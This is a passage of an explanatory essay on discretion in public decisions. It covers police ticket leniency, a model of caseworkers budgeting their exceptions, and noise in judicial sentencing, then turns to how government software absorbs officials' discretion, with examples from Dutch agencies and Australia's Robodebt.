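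The discount was not equally available. According to figures Gigafact (2021) took from the published article, 34% of white drivers' tickets were for 9 mph over, compared with 25% of minority drivers' tickets. Those figures alone don't prove discrimination, since the two groups might have driven at different speeds or met different officers. *A Few Bad Apples?* (Goncalves and Mello, 2021) estimated each officer's behaviour separately and concluded that 42% of officers discriminated. That is too many to attribute the disparity to a few individuals, though the paper did not find that most officers discriminated.

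Part of the gap comes from where drivers are stopped. Goncalves told Quartz in 2017 that if every officer treated minority drivers the way they treat white drivers, the gap would shrink only slightly, because leniency also differs between regions. In the published version of their paper, Goncalves and Mello find that moving lenient officers to different locations could effectively reduce the overall disparity. So even if each officer treats all drivers alike, a group can get less leniency if the lenient officers mostly work elsewhere.

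In *Police Discretion and Public Safety*, Goncalves and Mello (2025) examine whether officers' leniency does any good. They compare drivers' later records with what would have happened without discretion, which they estimate from officers who never depart from the official fines. They find that harsher fines reduce later offences and crashes, and that discretion makes the roads less safe overall. About half of this reduction in safety arises because officers give harsh fines to the drivers whom fines deter least. In the 2023 version of the paper, they suggest that this happens because officers prefer to be harsh with drivers who are likely to reoffend, and these drivers respond least to a harsher fine.

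If the aim of the fines is to prevent crashes, those officers used their discretion in a way that defeated that aim. Their reason was still plausible, because they were responding to a real difference between drivers, and many people would say that a likely reoffender should pay more.

### A limited supply of exceptions

Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) point out in *Budgeting Discretion* that officials often can't make as many exceptions as they would like. A shelter has only so many places, and a supervisor may tolerate a few departures from policy but not dozens. Making an exception for one person today can therefore mean refusing one to somebody else later. Most accounts of discretion instead treat each exception as a separate choice.

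One model of caseworker discretion is about homeless services. In each period, two households arrive and there is one place in better housing. By default, the place goes to the worse-off household. A caseworker who sees that the other household would benefit more can override the default and give that household the place. The gain from the override is the difference between the two households' benefits. If the worse-off household would benefit more, there is nothing to gain from an override.

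The caseworker has k overrides to use. Let V(n, k) be the total benefit she can expect from n later cases if she still has k overrides when they begin. She should use an override on the present case if its gain is at least

V(n, k) − V(n, k − 1)

which is the amount that she would lose in later cases by having one override fewer. The rule is the same as for a traveller with one free taxi voucher, who should use it now only if this trip is worth more than what the voucher will probably save later.

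Suppose an official has one override, and using it on any case brings a gain between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. On the last case she should use it whatever the gain, since it will be worthless afterwards, and the average gain will be 0.5. If one more case is to come, saving the override is therefore worth 0.5 on average, so she should use it now only for a gain of 0.5 or more.

With two later cases, saving it is worth more because she will have two chances to find a good use for it. Half the time, the next gain will be below 0.5 and she will wait for the last case, which brings 0.5 on average. The other half of the time, the next gain will be above 0.5, with an average of 0.75, and she will take it. The expected value of waiting is (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.75) = 0.625, so the present case has to offer at least that much. With three later cases the threshold rises to about 0.695.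 (In the authors' basic model, half of all cases offer no gain, which lowers these numbers. With one later case, the threshold would be 0.25.)

Now consider a household with a gain of 0.6, which could come first, second or third of three:

| Place in the queue | Threshold | Chance that the override is still available | Chance of an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.625 | 100% | 0% |
| Second | 0.5 | 62.5% | 62.5% |
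| Third | 0 | 31.25% | 31.25% |

The household's needs are the same in every row, yet its chance of getting the official's one exception ranges from zero to almost two in three. The official has no favourites and makes the best possible use of the exception. She could state her policy openly and apply it to anyone in the same position, but it would still treat households with identical needs differently because of their place in the queue.

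Pokharel and colleagues prove that the overall size of the gains from overrides does not affect how often a caseworker should use them. If every override did a hundred times as much good, saving one for later would also be worth a hundred times as much. The distribution of the gains does matter. If most overrides help a little but a rare one prevents a disaster, she should save them for the rare case. If they all help by similar amounts, waiting achieves little and she may as well use them early. In one comparison, a distribution with more extreme gains reduced the use of overrides in the first of two periods by 16%.

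### Mondays and October

Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with real decisions using administrative records from homeless services in St. Louis for 2008–2014. Caseworkers there placed households in either emergency shelter or transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more support. They relied on professional judgment at the time, so there was no official recommendation to override. The researchers instead reconstructed the usual pattern with a short decision tree that predicted each household's placement from 34 facts about it. They counted any placement that differed from the prediction as an override.

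This method has a weakness, because a caseworker who followed a consistent rule that the tree missed would appear to be making exceptions. When the researchers tried simpler and more complicated trees, the estimates stayed within the original margins of error.

The odds of an override were about 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and about 24% lower at weekends. If 20 in 100 placements from Tuesday to Friday were overrides, for example, nearly 24 in 100 Monday placements would be. Overrides were also more common in October, when the federal fiscal year begins, than in most later months. The odds were 41% lower in December than in October, and 29% lower in June.

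An override could move a household down to the shelter or up to transitional housing. The odds of a move down were 24% higher on Mondays, a statistically clear increase. The estimated increase in the odds of a move up was 14%, which is compatible with no difference. The falls in December and June are also clear only for moves down. The calendar results therefore don't show that caseworkers were more generous early in the week or year. They also aren't good evidence that caseworkers use up their generous exceptions early, because in the model a move down saves scarce housing for someone else.

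The researchers have other reasons to be cautious about the timing. Fewer staff work at weekends, and a household that has to wait until Monday may be in worse shape by then, so Monday's cases may really be different. In their simulations, the use of overrides is usually fairly steady when the gains have no extreme values. Only one example, a nearly uniform one in the two-period model, produces more overrides in the first period.

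The results on vacancies are more convincing. When 4.4 more households (one standard deviation) had left transitional housing in the previous week, the odds of moving a household down to the shelter were 19% lower. Two equally needy families could therefore get different placements because someone else had moved out. That is bad luck for one family, but a caseworker can't offer a place that doesn't exist. A benefit office that accepts only ten late claims a month because its supervisor is uneasy about accepting more has less of an excuse, since it set the limit itself.

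How a decision affects the official can matter too. In *The Pro-Social Motivations of Police Officers*, Chalfin and Goncalves find that officers make fewer arrests near the end of a shift, when an arrest is more likely to mean overtime, and that these arrests are of higher quality. They attribute this to the officers' preferences rather than to fatigue or department policy. The officers seem to become more selective, which is sensible, but a suspect they release at the end of a shift may be no different from one they arrested earlier in it.

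### Good judgment or favouritism?

Defenders of discretion say that officials notice things no rule could list, while people who distrust it say that officials help those they like. The same story can support both views. A teacher who bends a rule for a "good kid" may have recognised real effort, or may just prefer polite children.

Clients can't easily tell favouritism from an exception made for a confidential reason. In *Unofficial policy*, a study of homeless drug users in Hartford, Connecticut, nine participants who had stayed in shelters complained of favouritism over who got a bed, how long people could stay and who got help. One of them, Jose, thought that staff gave beds to people they liked. He may have been right, but a worker may also have moved someone up the list because of a threat from a violent partner, and been unable to tell the other residents.

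The evidence for favouritism is currently stronger than the evidence that officials' exceptions usually go to the people who would benefit most. The Florida study covers a very large number of similar decisions and finds that many officers gave minority drivers fewer discounts. In their St. Louis model, Pokharel and colleagues assume that caseworkers can see how much each household would gain. The records don't contain those gains, so they could not check whether the households that caseworkers moved up did better than others would have done.

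This difference in evidence is partly due to what agencies write down. A ticket records the driver's race and the charged speed, but not that the driver was rushing to a hospital, so researchers can detect bias much more easily than good judgment. Still, an agency that wants to defend its officials' discretion can hardly rely on unrecorded reasons. It could ask officials to explain each exception in a sentence, then check whether they made the same exception for other people with the same reason.

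## How much do human decisions on the same case differ?

An officer's tickets show how often he gives discounts, but not what a colleague would have charged the same driver. Seeing that directly requires several people to decide the same case, and courts and agencies rarely seek a second decision when one is enough. To get around this, researchers have asked judges to sentence imaginary offenders, compared judges who receive similar cases, and studied courts where several judges vote on the same defendant. Researchers were already studying such differences in 1932, when, according to the economist Leslie, criminologists in New Jersey documented wide differences between trial judges' sentencing habits.

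### One file, many judges

In 1974, Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge published a study of 50 federal judges in New York and two neighbouring states. The judges read identical pre-sentence reports, which describe the crime and the offender's background, and wrote down the sentences they would impose. Their sentences for one heroin dealer ranged from one to ten years in prison.

That range depends on only two of the 50 judges. It would have been just as wide if the other 48 had all chosen five years. A better measure is the expected difference between two judges picked at random.

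In a 1981 survey, 208 federal judges chose sentences for the same 16 cases, according to a 2021 essay by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’* The survey is a main example in their book *Noise* (2021), which gave the word "noise" its current meaning. The judges read short descriptions of the crime (robbery or fraud, violent or not) and the defendant (young or old, first-time or repeat offender, accomplice or principal). The average sentence was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years on average, according to the trio's summary, *Noise*, for Next Big Idea Club. The survey predates federal sentencing guidelines, so its figures don't describe American courts today.

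Some other figures from the survey make the judges' disagreement look greater than it is. UChicago News reports that the judges agreed unanimously on a prison term in only three of the 16 cases. But even if each of the 208 judges had a 99% chance of choosing prison, all of them would choose it only about one time in eight. Kahneman, a psychologist, told UBS that sentences for the same case can run from 15 days to 15 years, but that range describes only the most extreme judges.

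### Measuring bias and noise

Kahneman and his co-authors compare a judge to a bathroom scale. A scale is biased if it reads two kilos too high on average, and noisy if it gives the same person a different reading each time. Many scales are both biased and noisy.

For decisions that produce a number, such as months in prison, a standard formula connects the two faults:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

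Suppose the right penalty in a case is 3 months. Official A imposes 2 months and official B imposes 6, so their errors are −1 and +3. The average error is 1, which is the bias. Each official's error is 2 months away from that average, so the noise (the standard deviation of the errors) is 2. The squared errors are 1 and 9, and their mean is 5, which equals the bias squared plus the noise squared (1² + 2²).

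In another case where the right penalty is 3 months, both officials impose 6. They are now perfectly consistent, so the noise is zero, but the decisions are worse than before because the bias is 3 and the mean squared error is 9.

The formula treats a month too many as being as bad as a month too few. Anyone who thinks excessive punishment is worse than excessive leniency would have to weight the errors differently, and the simple addition would no longer hold. The formula is still useful because researchers can measure noise without knowing the right answer, which people seldom agree on in sentencing. In the first case, A and B are 4 months apart whether the right penalty is 3 months or 30.

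Researchers can also divide the noise in a whole court or agency, which Kahneman and colleagues call system noise, into parts:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

*Level noise* is variation that arises because some officials are harsher than others overall. *Pattern noise* arises because officials differ on particular kinds of case. The penalties from the two cases above show how to separate them:

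| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Official's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official A | 2 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| Official B | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Case average | 4 months | 6 months | 5 months |

A's average is 1 month below the overall average of 5, and B's is 1 month above it. Both differences square to 1, so the level variance is 1.

A imposes 2 months and then 6, while B imposes 6 both times. If the officials differed only in level, A would always be 1 month below the average for the case and B 1 month above it, so A would impose 3 and then 5, and B would impose 5 and then 7. Each of the four actual penalties differs from these figures by 1 month, so the pattern variance is also 1.

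The total is 2, which matches a direct calculation from the cases. In case 1, both penalties are 2 months from the case average, so the variance is 4. In case 2, the officials agree, so the variance is 0. The average of the two variances is 2.

A is more lenient than B in case 1 but not in case 2. Something about case 1 led A to impose a lighter penalty but didn't have that effect on B. The officials' averages don't show this difference, and on their own would make A look lenient in general.

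A may also just have been in a good mood that day. Variation in one person's decisions from one moment to the next is called *occasion noise*. When each official decides each case only once, the pattern term includes occasion noise. To separate the two, researchers would have to give A the same file again once she had forgotten it. If she chose 2 months each time, the pattern would be stable.

According to Kahneman and colleagues' book, level noise (differences in judges' average severity) and pattern noise (differences in how judges respond to particular cases) were about equally large among the 208 federal judges. Making the judges equally severe on average would therefore remove only about half of the variance in their sentences for the same case.

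### Two judges in one building

Sentencing surveys use imaginary defendants, so a judge's careless answer harms nobody, whereas asylum decisions affect real people. *Refugee Roulette* (Schoenholtz, Ramji-Nogales and Schrag, 2007) compared American asylum officers and immigration judges who worked in the same office and decided large numbers of claims from the same country. In the Miami immigration court, a Colombian applicant had a 5% chance of winning before one judge and an 88% chance before another. At one regional asylum office, some officers granted asylum to no Chinese applicants, while others granted it to as many as 68%.

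The Miami judges may have received different cases. TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University, notes in *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned* that asylum outcomes vary because some claims are stronger than others. But luck alone could not produce the 83-percentage-point gap between the Miami judges. If two judges each heard 50 claims, and every claim had a 47% chance of success, each judge's grant rate would typically be about 7 points away from 47%, and the two judges would seldom be more than 20 points apart.

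A systematic difference between their caseloads is harder to rule out. An applicant's chances depended strongly on having a lawyer, so a judge whose applicants mostly had none would grant fewer claims. But Schoenholtz and colleagues also found that the chances depended on the judge's gender and earlier career. Unequal caseloads may have contributed to the gap in Miami, but they would have had to be extraordinarily unequal to explain most of it.

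Comparing approval rates can also hide disagreement, because two judges who each approve half of their claims could still disagree about every applicant. Norris (2017), in *Judicial Errors*, studied this in Canadian refugee appeals, where a second judge reviews the cases that the first lets through. He used the second judges' decisions to check the first judges', and estimated that judges with the same approval rate would still disagree about 13% of claimants.

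A later version of *Judicial Errors* estimates that judges would disagree on at least 17% of appeals. That is large given that they approved only 14% of appeals on average. Two judges who each approved 14% at random would disagree on about 24%. The 17% estimate is 2.5 times the figure from existing methods.

### Are strict judges always strict?

Panels allow a more direct comparison, because several judges vote on the same defendant after hearing the same facts. BI Norwegian Business School's *Are strict judges always strict?* (2026) summarises a study by the economist Henrik Sigstad of more than 2,900 cases from courts in Norway, Brazil and the United States. Sigstad ranked the judges on each panel by how often they sided with the prosecution. In up to half of the cases in which the judges disagreed, a judge who was usually milder than a colleague voted for the harsher outcome while that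 colleague voted for the milder one.

It is easy to read too much into that figure. A panel of five judges contains ten pairs, and a panel of nine contains 36. A case counts towards the figure if even one pair is in the wrong order. The appendix to Sigstad, *Monotonicity among Judges*, gives a fuller picture:

| | São Paulo Appeal Court | Brazilian Superior Court | US Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|---|
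| Judges on the panel | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Cases | 1,306 | 76 | 1,516 |
| Cases with at least one pair reversed | 35% | 49% | 42% |
| Average number of reversed pairs in those cases | 2.0 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Cases with the strictest and mildest judges reversed | 4.3% | 2.6% | 1.1% |

The strictest judge on a panel hardly ever votes for the milder outcome when the mildest judge votes for the harsher one. Most such reversals, where the generally milder judge is the harsher one in a case, involve judges who are closer together in strictness. Judges Coelho and Castro, a typical pair of neighbours in the São Paulo ranking, decided 59 cases together. Coelho was harsher in 14% of them and Castro in 3%, and they voted the same way in the rest. Castro, the milder judge overall, was therefore the harsher one in two of their about ten disagreements.

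"Strict" and "lenient" are therefore reasonable descriptions of a judge's average, and they work well for the strictest and most lenient judges. They are a poor guide to how two ordinary judges will differ over a particular defendant. Sigstad was concerned with studies in which economists measure the effects of prison by comparing defendants sent to strict and lenient judges. He found that the reversals would usually cause little error in these estimates, because the judges who vote for the harsher outcome are still stricter on average than those who don't.

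Disagreement rates on panels probably understate how much judges would differ if they worked alone. Sigstad used the votes of the judges who voted first in São Paulo to calculate that two judges there would be expected to disagree in at least 7% of cases, but when they sat together they disagreed in 0.6%. Judges who vote later evidently tend to go along with their colleagues.

It is less clear why a mild judge is sometimes harsh. The business school's article suggests that someone might be tough on drug offences but easy on white-collar crime. In São Paulo, however, judges who were strict about drugs also tended to be strict about property, violent and economic crimes, though Sigstad warns that such tests are too weak to detect most reversals. In *Testing Identifying Assumptions in Examiner IV Designs*, Sigstad, Uhl and Šoltés (2026) have registered an experiment on this question with Polish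 prosecutors. Some will receive only shoplifting cases, and others a mixture of crimes. If the order of severity among prosecutors who see only shoplifting reverses as often as it does among the others, attitudes to whole categories of crime can't explain those reversals.

### Predicting the judge

If pattern noise is stable, someone who knows a judge's past decisions should predict the next one better than someone who knows only the law and the facts. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) tested this on 18,937 French appeal court rulings about where a child should live after the parents separate. Zambrano chose custody because French law gives judges so much discretion. The Civil Code lists factors they may consider, such as the child's wishes, but doesn't say how much each should count.

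Zambrano trained some statistical models on a single judge's rulings and another on many judges' rulings, with no information about which judge had made each one. He scored them by F1, which is high, out of 100, when a model finds most of the cases with a given outcome and raises few false alarms. The single-judge models scored up to 92.85, compared with 82.63 for the general model, which was trained on 20 to 100 times as many rulings. The single-judge models did not work well on other judges' rulings.

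This is good evidence that judges have lasting habits, but the 10 points don't measure how much those habits matter. The higher score comes from the best of many models. A judge who nearly always chose the mother would also be very easy to predict, and mothers won 67% of the rulings overall. The models' information about each case also came from the ruling, which judges write to support the decision they have reached. A judge who gives weight to a father's long working hours will mention them, while a colleague might leave them out.

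Still, a model could not learn habits that changed from day to day. To that extent, the French results suggest stable pattern noise rather than occasion noise.

### Parole before and after lunch

The most famous claim about occasion noise is that judges are harsher when they are hungry. Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso (2011) analysed 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, mostly on prisoners' requests for parole. Two food breaks divided the judges' day into three sessions. Prisoners succeeded about 65% of the time at the start of a session, but the rate fell almost to zero by the end and returned to about 65% after a break.

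Comparing parole rates before and after a meal break shows the effect of the meal only if the cases at the end of a session resemble those at the start. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard (2011) found that the parole board did not hear cases in random order. The board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break. Within each session, prisoners without a lawyer usually went last, and they were less likely to get parole at any time of day. Some of the fall in the parole rate during a session is therefore due to the order of the cases.

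Danziger and his colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they took lawyers into account, but the order of cases may have depended on other things that they had not recorded. Andreas Glöckner (2016) noted that favourable rulings took longer on average, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will tend to finish the session with refusals, whether or not he is hungry. Glöckner concluded from simulations that this could produce a good part of the drop in favourable rulings.

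The parole study is thus weak evidence that hunger changes decisions, and very weak evidence that the effect is so large. Occasion noise may still exist on a smaller scale. Kahneman and colleagues describe the effects of mood, fatigue and the weather on sentencing as "modest but detectable", which is more believable.

### Could some of the noise be good judgment?

Calling variation "noise" assumes that nobody wants it. Defenders of discretion can object that judges respond to details a researcher's summary leaves out, and that some of what looks like pattern noise is the individual attention people hope for from a judge.

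The lawyer's blog Simple Justice, in *the sound of uniqueness* (2021), objects that the 208 judges surveyed read only short descriptions and never heard what a defence lawyer would have told them about the client. Such gaps could create disagreement that would not arise in court. One judge might imagine the heroin dealer as an addict paying for his own supply, and another might imagine a businessman. If both had read the full file, they might have chosen similar sentences. Kahneman and his co-authors thought instead that judges should find it easier to agree about descriptions without distracting details.

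*Noise in judicial decision‐making* (Uhl and Pickett, 2025) examines the sentences that 232 candidates chose in a Polish exam for early-career judges. Every candidate received the same court file of more than 100 pages and had 390 minutes to choose a sentence and justify it at length. Uhl had doubted whether busy judges pay much attention to researchers' imaginary cases, but these candidates did pay attention because their careers depended on the result.

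The Cambridge Institute of Criminology reports that 54% of candidates gave the offender a suspended prison sentence, 30% community service, 9% immediate prison and 5% a fine. Two candidates picked at random would therefore choose different types of punishment about 61% of the time. Those who chose the same type often disagreed about the amount. Prison terms ran from a few months to several years, and the largest fines were many times the smallest.

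Missing details can't be the main reason for this disagreement, since every candidate had the whole file. The study is limited because the candidates had little experience, never saw the offender or heard his lawyer, and had no colleagues to tell them what the local court usually does. But they wanted to pass an exam, which gave them good reason to avoid eccentric sentences and should have made their answers more alike. The results also can't separate harsh candidates from those who reacted unusually to this case, because each candidate sentenced the offender only once.

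A better objection is that the judges had the same facts but weighed them differently. *Leniency Designs* (2025), a guide for economists, gives two reasons why decision-makers may rank the same cases in a different order. They may attach different weights to the same features, or the less skilled may make mistakes. Only mistakes are plainly a fault. Suppose one judge reduces a sentence because the offender has repented, and another would have reduced it only for a terrible childhood. Neither is showing favouritism, but the offender's sentence still depends on which judge he gets, and he can't choose.

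The decomposition also resolves part of the objection. If every official makes the same exception for hospital patients, the exception changes the average outcome for those cases but doesn't count as noise. Pattern noise includes only reactions that an official's colleagues don't share. A defender of discretion therefore has to argue that some officials see things that others miss, not just that some exceptions are good.

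In case 1, A imposed 2 months and B imposed 6. If 2 was right because A noticed a document in the file that B overlooked, the mean squared error is (0 + 16) / 2 = 8. Having A copy B would remove the noise but double the error to 16, while having B copy A would remove both. The noise figure falls to zero either way, so a court can't use it to decide which of them should change.

The judges' reasons might show why their decisions differ. If B reads the document and changes his mind, he had made a mistake. If he reads it and still thinks 6 months is right, they disagree about what should count, and more information won't help. None of these studies included this kind of follow-up with the judges, so nobody knows how much of the measured noise is insight, how much is error and how much is disagreement about values. The Polish results make it hard to believe that insight explains most of it, because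 the candidates had hours to read the same pages, and a third of them would have had to see something important that the others missed.

Judges find evidence of their own inconsistency uncomfortable. Plesničar (2024), in *The challenges of being imperfect*, studied how judges and prosecutors in Slovenia, which has no formal sentencing guidelines, reacted to inconsistencies in their own sentencing. Some rationalised their decisions, some relied on colleagues for advice, and some had written themselves a personal "sentencing code". Such a code should reduce occasion noise, the variation in one judge's decisions from day to day, but it doesn't bring her decisions closer to those of other judges, who may have different codes. Uhl thinks a judge can be the harshest in her district without knowing it, because she assumes the others sentence as she does.

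## What happened to discretion when rules were written into software?

Since the 1960s, governments have used computers for more and more of their work on benefits, taxes and fines. Some of the choices that officials used to make, often inconsistently, have gradually moved to the people who design the software. Officials still make others, but less visibly, when they decide what to type into it.

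### From the street to the system

The standard account of this change is Bovens and Zouridis's *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), which adds two later stages to Lipsky's street-level bureaucracy. In a *screen-level bureaucracy*, officials still handle cases, but a computer structures their choices with fixed forms and decision trees. In a *system-level bureaucracy*, computers process routine cases from start to finish, and an official looks at a case only if the citizen complains or objects. The account covers large agencies that make thousands of similar legal decisions. Bovens and Zouridis left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way.

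One of their two cases is the Dutch system of student grants. Officials originally decided whether a student was gifted enough and poor enough for a grant, and how much to pay. They knew many of the students and sometimes telephoned to ask how they were doing. They could use their discretion to estimate the income of shopkeepers who kept no proper accounts, or to give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

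The first computers, in the mid-1960s, only stored information and printed the officers' decisions. But a computer can print a standard letter only if somebody has defined the standard cases, and standard cases require standard information. Automating each step therefore led the agency to standardise the one before it. By the early 1980s, officers did little more than press a button to accept the computer's proposal. In 1986, a new Student Finance Act set out the assessment in detail, and form processors replaced the officers. After a reorganisation that began around 1996, students increasingly entered their own data, and the form processors began to disappear too.

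Traffic fines changed more suddenly. Until 1990, speeding was a criminal matter in the Netherlands. A police officer could let a driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could reduce the fine or drop the case, and a judge made the final decision. In 1990 the government moved ordinary traffic offences into administrative law and set up a central collection agency. A camera now photographs the licence plate, police staff forward the data, and a computer issues the fine. The fine for driving 15 km/h over the limit is the same whatever the circumstances. Under the old system, a driver who could show that a traffic sign had been missing might get a lower fine, but the new law ruled this out. The agency's first penalty notices did not include its telephone number.

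| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student grant | An officer judges the student's need and sets the amount | An officer approves the computer's proposal, or a clerk types in the form | The student enters the data and the computer issues the decision |
| Speeding fine | A police officer, a prosecutor and a judge can each be lenient | Staff enter data, check addresses and process payments | Linked computers issue and collect the fine |
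| Who can make an exception | Whoever handles the case | An official, usually after an objection | The designers in advance, or an official after an objection |

The laws of 1986 and 1990 removed choices that officials had lawfully made before, so the computers were not alone in reducing this discretion. As Bovens and Zouridis point out, rules are much easier to turn into code than standards. An agency that wants to automate therefore has a reason to ask for more detailed rules, which leave officials less to decide.

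Bovens and Zouridis also saw a benefit for citizens, since a computer's decision isn't influenced by seeing whether someone came by car. They cite Groothuis and Svensson (2000), who found that the legal quality of decisions improved greatly when expert systems fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the support was incomplete, because officials relied on the system too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis therefore suggested that the screen-level bureaucracy might be the worst of the three kinds of bureaucracy, with officials still responsible for decisions they no longer really make.

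### What the designer decides

The benefit with the 30-day deadline shows where the discretion goes. A programmer might write the deadline like this:

```
start = end of last shift, from the employer's report
        (if missing: date of the last wage payment)
end   = time the claim reaches the agency
days  = end − start, rounded up to a whole number
if days > 30, refuse
```

Suppose a man finishes his last shift at 5 pm on 1 March. He posts his claim on 29 March and it reaches the agency at 6 pm on 31 March, 30 days and one hour after the shift. The program rounds this up to 31 days and rejects the claim. If the programmer had chosen to round down, or to use the postmark date, he would have been in time. If his employer had failed to file a report and his last wages had arrived on 25 February, the count would have started several days earlier, and he would have been late even if the program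 rounded down.

A clerk answers the same questions one claimant at a time, with the file open. She can telephone the employer about the missing date, and she can be generous about the extra hour for one man and strict about it for the next. The programmer also exercises discretion, because the legislature set a limit of 30 days and left these questions open, but he answers each one once, without a claimant in front of him. If 500 people a year file in the first few hours after the thirtieth day, his choice to round up decides all 500 cases.

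Writing a rule into software removes the variation between clerks, but it also makes the choice of how to apply the rule harder to see. A refusal letter gives the number of days but not how they were rounded. A minister who would want to know about a new ground for refusal may never hear of a line of code that has the same effect. Bovens and Zouridis mention a student finance case in which the administrative court rejected the agency's interpretation of the rules on travel expenses, which the agency had built into its algorithm.

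They concluded that building such a system is a form of legislation and should be subject to public control. They wanted parliament to see, before a new law took effect, which policy choices coding it would involve. An audit office or a separate supervisor could inspect the systems later. Agencies should also publish their decision trees and checklists online so that citizens could check them and go to court. For cases that no designer foresaw, they proposed hardship clauses, panels of clients to help refine the system, and a guarantee that a staff member would look at a person's situation on request.

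Publishing the code would help the man who was an hour late, because he could find the rounding rule and challenge it. It would do little for a hospital patient when the form has no field for her discharge letter. She needs someone who can depart from the code, and she needs to know that she can ask.

### When one agency's output is another's input

The student grant system that Bovens and Zouridis described was already linked to other agencies' computers, so it could use, for example, income data from the tax authorities. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) updated the account with two case studies from 2015 and 2016. By then, these chains of linked agencies had grown longer.

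When parents in the Netherlands register a birth, the municipality's data go to the Social Insurance Bank, which prepares an application for child benefit and asks the parents to check it. The computer decided 77% of these applications in 2014. Officials handled the others, which either posed a possible fraud risk or had an international element, such as a birth abroad, that was too complicated or expensive to code. Income tax works similarly. The computer decides about 90% of the 11 million returns filed each year, and fraud-risk rules in the software select the rest for officials.

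The designers of those rules control who gets a human decision. A tax official may have plenty of discretion over the returns that reach her, but she can't use it for a taxpayer whose unusual circumstances did not trigger a flag.

The tax decision also fixes a person's official income, which other agencies use for their own means-tested schemes. One wrong figure can therefore lead to several wrong decisions, even if every later agency follows its rules. Correcting the figure may not undo them. Zouridis and colleagues found that staff sometimes could not delete a coded decision after the agency had withdrawn it, and could only add a note that it was wrong.

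They also report that the decision rules were almost untraceable. Both agencies used old software that staff had extended for years, and even IT experts could not separate the rules from the rest of the administrative process. This is a serious problem for the 2002 proposal to publish decision trees, because an agency has to identify its rules before it can publish them.

Developers, meanwhile, had gained more freedom. At the traffic fine agency, a small group worked in a separate building and suggested new applications and improvements to its managers. Data analysts had gained discretion too, by looking for patterns that indicate which tax returns to check or which debts are worth pursuing. Managers and ministers still had to approve the changes. Zouridis and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had systematically studied whether democratic control over this work had become stronger or weaker.

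### Do officials really lose their discretion?

An official who can't override a program's decision may still be able to change the data it uses. A clerk who knows that the code "hospital stay" leads to an extension might enter it for a woman who was seriously ill at home. Zouridis and colleagues recognise that officials sometimes manipulate what they enter to get the outcome they want. They cite Jorna and Wagenaar (2007), who concluded that discretion in such agencies becomes concealed instead of moving elsewhere. A concealed exception is hard to defend as fair, because the woman's file looks like any other hospital case and nobody can check whether the clerk does the same for other people who are ill at home.

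*Automation and discretion* (de Boer and Raaphorst, 2021) surveyed 549 inspectors at the Dutch food and consumer product safety authority to test how a partly automated system affects the officials who use it. The inspectors visit places such as restaurants, slaughterhouses and farms. Some used a program called INSPECT, which turned their observations into a verdict that could include a fine. They needed a supervisor's permission to depart from the verdict.

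The 82 inspectors who used INSPECT felt that they had less discretion than non-users did. The published coefficient implies a gap of roughly half a point on a ten-point scale, which is small for a system that required permission for every departure. Users also scored higher on a "legal" style, which means applying rules rigidly and stressing sanctions, and on an "accommodation" style, which here means taking account of other people's opinions, such as those of fellow inspectors. Users and non-users did not clearly differ on "facilitation", the style closest to leniency, which includes explaining the rules and weighing mitigating circumstances.

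These results are weak evidence that software makes officials rely more on rules and shared routines. Only the difference in legal style meets the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The survey ran only once, in autumn 2018, so it can't show that anyone changed after starting to use INSPECT. The inspectors' sense of having less discretion also did not explain their stricter style. Researchers could not follow the inspectors for long because the minister stopped the program's development in April 2019 over its cost and poor management.

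INSPECT still needed a human inspector. *Can Robots Understand Welfare?* (Considine, McGann and colleagues, 2022) examined an Australian plan to replace employment advisers with an online service for most unemployed people. The software would draw up each person's job plan from coded rules and add demerit points when the person did not confirm that they had followed it. The points would trigger a sanction at certain thresholds.

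Their best example is a jobseeker who may be excused for missing an appointment because of a "personal crisis". The death of a pet may not count if the person had only just bought it, but it may well count if the pet was a dog that had been the only companion of someone who had lived alone for ten years. A designer could add a field for dead pets, and perhaps another for how long the owner had lived alone, but there would always be cases the fields didn't cover.

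Removing the adviser also removes information. Australia decides how much help people need partly by asking about matters such as mental illness, criminal convictions and domestic violence. Many people disclose these only later, in meetings with an adviser, who can then have the person moved to more intensive support. Online, a mistaken first assessment is likely to stand. This objection is harder for supporters of automation to answer than an appeal to compassion, because it means the software would be applying its own rules to the wrong facts.

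Considine and colleagues do not idealise the advisers. Employment services often concentrate on the people who are easiest to place in jobs and neglect the rest. An online service would also spare jobseekers travel, queues and some humiliation. Their article is an argument about a service that had not yet launched nationally, so it can't show how often these harms or benefits occurred. But they do show that software can also be unfair, citing a study of the Flemish employment service by Desiere and Struyven (2021) in which an algorithm estimated each jobseeker's risk of long-term unemployment. Among people who found work, those born outside Belgium were more than twice as likely as those born there to have been wrongly classed as high-risk.

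### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when a designer's shortcut is wrong. The government wanted to recover benefits it had supposedly overpaid since 2010–11. According to Services Australia, the agency that now runs these payments, the scheme began as a pilot in early 2015 and continued under various names until late 2019. The agency compared the income people had reported while on benefits with their tax records. If a difference remained unexplained, it used *income averaging*, dividing the person's annual income evenly across 26 fortnights.

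Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, so averaging income can produce a debt that the person doesn't owe. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, from July to December, then stops working in January to study. She claims a benefit for the next 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no income. For simplicity, assume that the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100.

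| While she is on the benefit | Her real income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | A$0 | A$26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | A$0 | 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$450 |
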